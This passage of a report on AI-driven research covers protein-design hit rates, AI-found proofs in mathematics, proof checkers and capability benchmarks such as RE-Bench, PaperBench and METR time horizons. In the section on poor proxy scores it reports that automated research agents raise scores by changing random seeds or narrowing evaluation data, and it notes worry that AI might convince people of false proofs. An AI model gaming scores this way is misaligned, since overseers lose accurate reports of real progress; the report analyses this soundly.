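| GPT-6.2: shapes of new small proteins | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
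| GPT-6 models: new binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| GPT-6 models: new sequences for parts of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |
| Claude: new small proteins, using specialized tools | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

The two high rates are for an easier task, in which the model changed proteins that already bound their targets. For entirely new proteins, the 10.9% rate is lower than the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. But it includes successes on all five targets, and random proteins would almost never bind. GPT-6.2 had help with the sequences and the selection, so the 10.9% reflects that help as well as the model's own ability.

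People chose 16 targets for Claude and wrote it about 16,000 words of instructions, a third of them scientific guidance and the rest mostly about managing the work. Claude then researched the targets, decided where on each one a protein should attach, installed and ran public design programs, and ranked 30 designs per target. People placed the orders for these designs without changing them. Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing which model had produced each one or how highly Claude had ranked it.

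That check was unusually careful, and it showed that the result depends heavily on the target. On one target, 72 of 90 designs bound, and on another none did. The differences between 11%, 19% and 27% therefore mean little unless the targets and test conditions match. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, reports that Claude beat the hit rates of all its public design competitions. Shanehsazzadeh, more cautiously, reports a higher rate on four of six shared targets when all of Claude's attempts are pooled. Claude's instructions also included a reading list with results from four of the competitions, which the original entrants did not have.

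The same project shows why computer predictions cannot yet replace laboratory tests. Claude used prediction programs to choose its designs, and designs with better scores bound more often. But the three targets where it did worst had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while two successful targets had 0.72, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the scores. This is a reason for caution about another OpenAI result, in which an unreleased model scored 43.7% on a computer-scored design test, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. 凤凰网 notes that this result has not yet been confirmed by experiment.

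Laboratory results are also imperfect. For 89% of the designs that both laboratories measured, Adaptyv Bio's verdict agreed with whether Twist Bioscience obtained a usable binding measurement. One target clumped during the tests, leaving another 120 designs with no usable result. Anthropic used fixed rules to combine the laboratories' data, but wrote them after the results had arrived. It released the measurements, so outsiders can check whether different rules would change the count.

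### New compared with what

Confirming a prediction by experiment cannot show that the idea behind it is new. Suppose published work shows that half the drugs in a certain class help a particular kind of cell. A system reads the papers and picks an untested drug from the class, and a laboratory confirms that it works. The finding is valid and new for that drug, but choosing from the class at random would have succeeded half the time, so the success is very weak evidence of the system's ability to form hypotheses. A better test would compare its choices with those of a simple rule, such as trying the next drug in the same class.

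The developers of these systems judged novelty by very different standards. A compound from the A-Lab counted as new if chemists had not reported it, a drug from Robin if no one had proposed it for the disease, and an effect from AutoCog if three standard theories did not predict it. Shanehsazzadeh searched for known proteins with similar sequences and found no close match for 98% of Claude's designs. That rules out copying, but a random string of amino acids would almost certainly pass the same check. Getting the proteins to bind was harder, and the methods for designing them came from other people. For eight of ten targets with a known natural binding site, at least 91% of Claude's designs also aimed at that site.

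A known idea can still matter for a capability threshold, because an idea that works can be used to cause harm whether or not it is original. But an AI system that mainly extends known ideas may slow down when it runs out of promising ones, and none of these results shows how soon that would happen.

### Waiting for the experiment

Physical tests also limit how often a system can learn from its mistakes. If making and testing a set of proteins takes three weeks, even a system that designed them instantly would get through only about 17 cycles a year.

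Running more tests at once helps only partly. Anthropic could send hundreds of designs to the laboratories together, which greatly improved its chance of finding some that worked. But Claude had already finished its work when the measurements arrived, so it couldn't use them to revise its designs. Testing 30 designs in one batch gives fewer chances to learn than testing ten, studying the failures, and repeating this twice.

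Online psychology experiments are much faster, but AutoCog still completed only five cycles in each run with people, and Prystawski and colleagues describe collecting new data as a major bottleneck. Auto-Psych's live runs and follow-up study involved more than 3,000 participants. Protein design required spending on computing before any laboratory work began. Claude had a computing budget of $10,000 for a single-target campaign, or $50,000 for a campaign covering 14 targets, about $3,600 each. On the 13 targets that allow a comparison, the same model's hit rate was 36.7% with the larger budget per target and 26.7% with the smaller one. The sessions with the larger budget per target were also each devoted to one target, so the narrower focus may explain part of the improvement.

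Automation can remove some of the delay, especially the time samples spend waiting for a person, but it cannot make yeast grow or a disease progress much faster. Although FutureHouse went from the idea for Robin to a finished paper in about two and a half months, a clinical trial to find out whether ripasudil slows vision loss would take years.

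## Discoveries in mathematics and algorithms

A computer can check a proof or time a program in minutes or hours, so research on mathematics and algorithms avoids the long wait for physical experiments. An AI system can make thousands of attempts and learn from each one. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems in these fields that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

### Search against a score

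AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improves computer programs through a process similar to selective breeding. A person supplies a working program and a scorer, a second program that measures how good the first one is. A language model reads some of the best versions so far, along with their scores, and proposes changes. The scorer runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps the good ones for the next round. It keeps many versions rather than only the highest-scoring one, because a version with a slightly lower score may contain an idea that leads to a better program later.

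One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a faster way to multiply two four-by-four matrices. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. In this task, the score measured exactly what the researchers wanted, which was fewer multiplications, and a computer could check that the answers were exactly right.

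Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of the software that trains its Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. This contributed to AI R&D, but the gain was tiny compared with the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold.

*AI-Driven Research at Berkeley* describes tests of three similar tools on ten research problems in areas such as networking and databases. Most solutions took less than eight hours to find and cost under $30. The tools only proposed and evaluated solutions, so people still had to supply the problem and a way to measure success.

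Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is a simpler loop. A person writes the instructions, and an agent changes the program that trains a small language model. The program runs for five minutes, and a scorer measures how well the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another.

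### When the score is a poor stand-in

People usually want a better large model after weeks of training, and five minutes of training is only a rough guide to that. A change that helps a small model learn quickly at the start might not help a large one.

An agent can also raise the score without improving the method. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, note that loops with a single score do this by changing the random seed or narrowing the evaluation data. A loop that keeps every change that raises the score will also keep a lucky seed.

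Even an accurate score depends on choices about how to weight results. Zhang and colleagues had agents develop controllers for a simulated four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. Their score combined the success rates at six obstacle densities and gave the most weight to the densest. A change that raised the success rate by ten percentage points at the highest density but lowered it by eight at each of the three lowest would slightly increase the total score. The loop would therefore keep the change, although the robot would do worse at half of the densities.

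The group's earlier loop, modeled on autoresearch, also drifted towards small refinements of its best configuration and stopped testing ideas about why anything worked. In the new system, agents had to write down a prediction before each experiment, along with the result that would prove it wrong, and could not edit either afterwards. The agents refuted about three-quarters of their own hypotheses. This is encouraging, but both versions of the new system required these predictions, so the only evidence that recording them stopped the drift is the comparison with the older loop.

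In one of the two versions, agents could consult a profile of one researcher's scientific taste. The version without the profile produced the best trained controller. Only agents with the profile explored adjusting the robot's behavior after training. The profile affected what the agents explored, but this earned them no credit in the score.

### A counterexample in geometry

Searching for solutions with higher scores requires a scoring method that gives slightly better attempts higher scores than slightly worse ones. An unfinished proof has no obvious score, so the systems that produced most of the proofs of 2026 relied much more on long chains of reasoning.

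The earliest of these results concerns points on a flat surface. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. In an ordinary square grid, each point has four neighbors at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives slightly more pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he conjectured that the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

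In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a positive constant. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the number of points must grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^21 for the number of pairs per point to double, but any positive constant δ eventually gives more pairs than Erdős's grid.

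*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof. The proof starts from a grid in which each point has a position in many planes at once. The grid comes from a number system in which many steps between points have length exactly one in every plane. Keeping only one plane gives a flat arrangement where those steps still have length one and no two points coincide. Each extra plane multiplies the number of points by one fixed factor and the number of available steps by another, so the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of points, which the conjecture ruled out.

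OpenAI (2026) reports that it ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, without targeting this one in particular. The announcement gives no running time. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent to improve the explanation. Nine outside mathematicians examined and confirmed the proof, shortened it, and showed that part of it was more complicated than necessary.

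### Four hypotheses about computing

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs exponential time, meaning that in the worst case each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. Computer scientists then relied on this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

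On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, about 28 times what Chan and colleagues assumed for a research task of up to eight hours. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

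Neither algorithm will solve a real puzzle faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables. The result is important for theory, and it is good evidence of deep reasoning but not of an ability to make software faster.

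Two other standard assumptions had been disproved earlier in October. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and goes back to work by Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars in 1995. The obvious methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The second sets a similar limit of n³ for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a map. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams made it prominent in 2010. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that lowers both exponents. Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both specialists in the field, simplified and strengthened the proof, and their paper gives exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the steps, before counting overhead.

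In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The startup's system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. A proof checker confirmed the proof, and Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through and understood it.

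The largest effort was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to show that the equations can break down in finite time. That is about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, and a proof checker confirmed the result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on related problems, disputes OpenAI's account of how the work began, a question that a proof checker cannot settle.

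### What a proof checker checks

Lean, the checker used for most of these results, is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can verify every step. Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow from the earlier ones. This makes it a much better verifier than a referee, who may get tired or be persuaded by a confident tone. It is also better than most scoring programs, because an agent cannot get a partly wrong proof accepted by trying many variations.

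Lean verifies a theorem as it is written in Lean, so someone still has to confirm that it is the intended theorem. A version that assumed the puzzle had only ten variables would pass every check but prove nothing of interest. Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that AI models compared the Lean version of Anthropic's proof with the printed one. The refutation depends less on that comparison than it would if this were the only proof, because two companies reached the same conclusion independently and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

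A correct proof can also be hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that another of OpenAI's papers buried its most interesting ideas and that the Lean proof did nothing to explain them. OpenAI seems to accept that correct proofs can still need explaining. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups that would make sense of them. Impagliazzo and Paturi are among those reviewing the refutation of their hypothesis.

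### Solved problems that already had solutions

Proof checkers do not test whether a result is new, and this led to an embarrassing mistake in October 2025. People at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published. They had taken the word "open" from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, where it meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Bloom objected, and the announcement was taken down. Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't* recounts the episode and notes that Bloom later put his name to the paper confirming the unit distance result.

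Finding a forgotten paper that solves a problem is useful, but it is a different ability from solving the problem. Such papers also create a risk of contamination, because a model may have been trained on the answer to a problem that is wrongly listed as unsolved.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties, used GPT-5.2 on batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, which he described as probably the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

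By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728. This time other users searched for an earlier answer and found none, and an AI tool called Aristotle certified the logic. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems listed as open. It separately counted four problems that its system had solved and nine whose solutions were already in the literature. A single total would have been misleading, since more than two-thirds of the solutions were old.

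For the unit distance problem, OpenAI had outside specialists examine the proof before announcing the result. Alon and colleagues also traced where the ideas came from. Mathematicians had used similar number systems for decades to design codes and pack spheres, and had counted the relevant steps in any one system. The new idea was to use an endless sequence of ever larger systems. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, criticized OpenAI's paper for failing to cite closely related work. Colleagues assume that a person who leaves out such references did not know the work, but they cannot assume this about a model trained on most of the literature.

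### How original the reasoning was

A theorem can be new even if every method in its proof is old. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Several experts added that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample because it would probably have needed new tools.

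Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to measure this. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t given a k-bit hint. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^k possible hints, so the difficulty of the proof is roughly 2^k + t. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, because the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers would count it as more than one bit because almost everyone expected the conjecture to be true. Even so, he guesses the hints for this proof would be fairly short, and shorter than those for the best-known human proof on a closely related problem.

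The argument for originality is that good mathematicians had not found the answer. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a similar counterexample and given up. He had thought of using ever larger number systems but found the idea intimidating. Sawin explains that the natural way to extend Erdős's grid gives no sign that a different number system would help. Wood believes the nine experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a particular reason to do so. These views are compatible, since the model showed ingenuity and also spent a long time on an approach that people thought would fail.

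Later results have weakened the argument that AI is good only at finding counterexamples. The refutations of the three hypotheses about running time do resemble counterexamples, because they overturn a common belief by constructing something. But the Aaronson–Ambainis result is a proof of a conjecture, and in October OpenAI's models also found a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle.

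### Which parts of research the systems did

The model carried out several parts of the research loop on the unit distance problem without human guidance. Its recorded reasoning shows it forming hypotheses, testing them and deciding what to try next. Arul Shankar, who read the record, reports that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the important one.

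But people had stated the problems. Bloom had spent years collecting Erdős's questions and working out what the ambiguous ones meant. In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems, and people had already written all 353 in formal logic. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine mathematicians, says that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas AI has been most productive when it goes through whole lists and solves a small share.

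Working through a list of problems also means that failures do little harm if a reliable verifier can reject them. The agent solved nine of 353 problems, and its failures on the other 97% did no harm because its wrong answers did not count. In a field without such a verifier, somebody would have to find the nine correct answers among hundreds of plausible ones. Wood warns that even in mathematics, it may be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

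Mathematics has no noisy measurements. A prover never has to decide whether a faint difference between two growth curves is real, or whether a poor fit to X-ray data means that the sample is a different compound. AI R&D falls between mathematics and experimental science. Making a program run faster is similar to the problems that AlphaEvolve solves, but deciding whether a small improvement in a short training run will hold in a model a thousand times larger requires judgement about uncertain evidence. A proof gives little indication of whether a system has that judgement.

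The most worrying lesson for a capability threshold may be how long an ability can go unnoticed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had made ten advances in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people then gave some of the same problems to models already available, and that two of these models proved one of the results in an ordinary chat window. The later attempts were a little easier, because knowing that a problem has a solution is a hint. But the available models already had at least some of the ability before anyone asked them the right question.

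## Controlled tests of single research skills

Controlled tests can reveal an ability before anyone happens to give a model a problem that would show it. Each model gets the same task, tools and time, and in the best tests people do too. Most tests cover a single part of research, which is cheaper to test and easier to score than a whole project.

### Carrying out experiments

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, tests the engineering side of AI research. It has seven environments, each with a starting point and a scorer. The tasks are to speed up a training script, write a fast program for a graphics chip, use small experiments to choose the settings for a much larger one, repair a damaged model, build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations, train the small model GPT-2 to answer questions, and write software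 that helps an older model solve programming puzzles.

Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts under conditions close to those of the AI agents. Scores were compared by total time, which could cover several attempts, of which only the best counted. With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, which meant four full attempts for the experts and many shorter ones for the agents, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

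The agents wrote and tested code more than ten times faster than people, which gave them an early lead. They then gained little from extra time, whereas the experts got to know the problem and kept improving. A test that stopped after two hours would have made the agents look far better than experts at AI research. The agents used 2024 models, so the ranking is out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust any comparison between people and AI that uses only one time limit.

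RE-Bench gives the model a problem and a score that shows whether each change helped. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can improve something measurable, but little evidence about whether it would have chosen a problem worth solving.

### Repeating published research

A replication test gives an agent a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent has to write all the code itself and may not look at the original code. A fresh computer then runs the agent's code from the beginning, which makes it hard for the agent to get credit by typing in the published numbers.

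Each paper has a marking scheme, which its authors helped write and the agent does not see. The schemes for the 20 papers contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total. Each requirement concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. A language model marks the attempts because a human expert would need tens of hours for each one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, with an average score of 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The agents were better at writing code than at getting results from it. On a version that graded only the code, o1 scored 43.4%. On the full test, the agents' programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed, so many can't have done much experimenting.

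Those scores are from April 2025 and are very weak evidence about current models. A high score today would also be harder to interpret, because the papers and much of their code have been public since 2024 and a newer model may have been trained on them. Blocking the authors' websites during the test does not remove that contamination.

CORE-Bench, an easier replication test from Princeton University, provides the original code, which the agent must get running to answer questions about the output. Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared it solved in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the benchmark's own agent software and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting marking errors raised the second figure to 95%, which suggests that the 42% score greatly understated the model's ability.

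### How to calculate a time horizon

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, since 21% on PaperBench and 78% on CORE-Bench have no common unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed using human working time. They paid skilled professionals to do software tasks that ranged from seconds to many hours, and took the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

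p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is 50%. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal (h/t)^β. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. The odds fall by the same factor of 16 that the length grows by, so β is 1. The odds on one-hour tasks then equal h, so the 50% horizon is four hours.

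METR (2026) gives the formula for any other success rate, t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The model in the example has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. The 50% figure is therefore of little use to someone who needs reliable work. For the real models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

They found a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). The horizon doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The pace has increased since. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

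METR added longer tasks for its November update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task.

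A horizon of a week does not mean that an AI can work alone for a week or do every week-long job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times used to measure horizons are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer who does not know the project. When Kwa and colleagues used tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes an experienced engineer at an AI company one day might therefore count as a task of one to several weeks.

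### When the tasks are too short

In May 2026 METR added a warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a stronger model succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks, and that the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours. Its horizon now lies beyond every task it has attempted, and depends almost entirely on how it did on the longest ones:

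| Success on 16-hour tasks | Calculated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 75% | 83 hours |
| 80% | 189 hours |
| 85% | 852 hours |

A difference of ten percentage points changes the answer by a factor of ten. If the set has only ten tasks of that length, one extra success makes that difference. Similarly, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was so high because nearly all the tasks were too easy to show where the model would start to fail.

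A related project, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but the researchers ran out of hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve no longer fitted well. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail them all. They disclosed this and tried other assumptions, but their estimate depends partly on results that nobody has observed.

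The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no person completed, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Such errors affect all models alike, so they don't change the trend. An exception would be if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short.

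Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A few quick doublings within the 2-to-30-minute range would have looked like a sudden jump in ability.

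Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's method ignores this variation and so describes only tasks of typical difficulty. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, especially where the model usually succeeds, so an 80% horizon calculated this way is probably much too long.

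The largest gap is between test tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal OpenAI and Google data on tasks from the companies' own work. At 80% success, it puts the time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates for comparable models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates were converted from a general benchmark index, which may account for part of the gap, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But even if the gap were overstated fivefold, it would still be large. It also fits the finding of Kwa and colleagues that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, where nobody has defined success in advance.

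### Ideas before and after the experiment

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested the ability to come up with research ideas, which is much harder to measure. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 language processing researchers, some to write proposals and others to judge them. The judges, who did not know which proposals came from people and which from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the AI's ideas as more novel and perhaps slightly less feasible. Gupta and Pruthi later found copied methods in proposals from this system.

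When sorting good proposals from bad ones, the judges agreed with each other only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the system generated on a topic were distinct.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a human or AI idea to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which new judges then rated. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

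A research proposal leaves out most of what can go wrong, and a fluent description makes it easy to imagine the experiment succeeding. The finished paper shows whether the method beat a sensible alternative. In this study, the same ideas were judged differently before and after they were carried out, so any test that stops at the proposal is hard to trust, whether it favors AI or people. The study was small and used an old model, so it doesn't show that today's AI has worse ideas than people.

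### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue, by checking whether models choose between AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

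This selection was necessary because researchers disagree so much. Before the discussions, they agreed on an estimated 53% of choices. Agreement rose to 68% with discussion and strong confidence, and to 77% when a clear difference in score was also required. The human figure was therefore measured on fairly easy choices.

The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. Fable 5 was at the edge of that range, and it was the best of many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. It scored higher, 69%, on pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it.

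Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Being good at general agent tasks does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement. But a test this small could easily miss a real difference of five or ten points between models.

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the right answer is whatever experienced researchers preferred. Opinions changed so much in the Stanford experiment once the work was done that some of these preferences would probably change too if the proposals were carried out. A model could in principle lose points for correctly disagreeing with the researchers. There is no evidence that this happened, but a score near chance could mean either that a model has bad judgement or that it has good judgement that differs from the researchers'.

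METR's November update tested judgement by asking models to design evaluations that its staff might use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The design task is more convincing evidence of weakness than TASTE, because the staff judged finished work that they had a reason to want. But there were few such tasks, and the judges all came from one organization with its own needs.

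### Saturation

Tests with automatic scoring have the opposite problem, because models soon do too well on them. Anthropic has repeatedly asked its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the models made it about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 about 52 times faster. For comparison, Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it about 4 times faster.

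This score has no upper limit, so the task can still show that one model is better than another, but it is saturated as a test of whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 a developer could argue that a model that did worse than a skilled person on such a task was unlikely to replace research engineers. By April 2026 developers could no longer make that argument, and a rise in the score from 52 to 100 would not give them a new one. A score 13 times the human one also does not mean that research is 13 times faster, because the rest of the project still takes time.

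Harder tasks make a test useful again for a while, but they are increasingly expensive. If the tasks are week-long, testers must either have people spend weeks on them or guess how long they would take. Meanwhile, companies have fallen back on judgement, as Anthropic did when it could no longer clearly rule out that a model had reached its entry-level threshold.

Another approach is to measure people and AI working together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a training script, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this difference arose because better researchers chose the better model. But the pilot covered only one task,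 and it compared the two models only with each other, so it does not measure how much either helped compared with no AI.

### What a pass or a failure rules out

If a capability requires a certain skill, a model without that skill lacks the capability. For example, a model that could not get any experiment to run could not do experimental research alone, however good its ideas. Developers like tests of single skills because one clear failure can show that a model lacks the capability and save them the work of building a test of the whole research loop.

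The argument holds only if the model really lacks the skill and the skill is necessary, and both are easy to misjudge. CORE-Bench shows how easily weak software around a model can hide a skill. Necessity is much less obvious for judgement than for running code. A person who picks bad ideas wastes months, but an AI system might test 20 ideas in a day and keep the one that works. If experiments need little compute and the results are easy to check, poor scores on TASTE are no reassurance. They are more reassuring where each experiment uses a large share of a company's chips, because the company can then run only a few and must choose them well.

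Success in every separate skill is much weaker evidence. Suppose research needs six skills in turn and a model gets each right 90% of the time. If mistakes are independent and nothing catches them, the model will complete one cycle correctly 53% of the time and five in a row only 4% of the time. A good check at the end of each cycle would greatly raise these rates, since the model could notice a mistake and try again. But it would have to do so without a scorer, which most tests of execution provide.

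In tests of single skills, the test designers also do part of the work for the model: they decide how to divide the work into tasks, what information is relevant, and what counts as finished. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

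## Controlled tests of a whole research project

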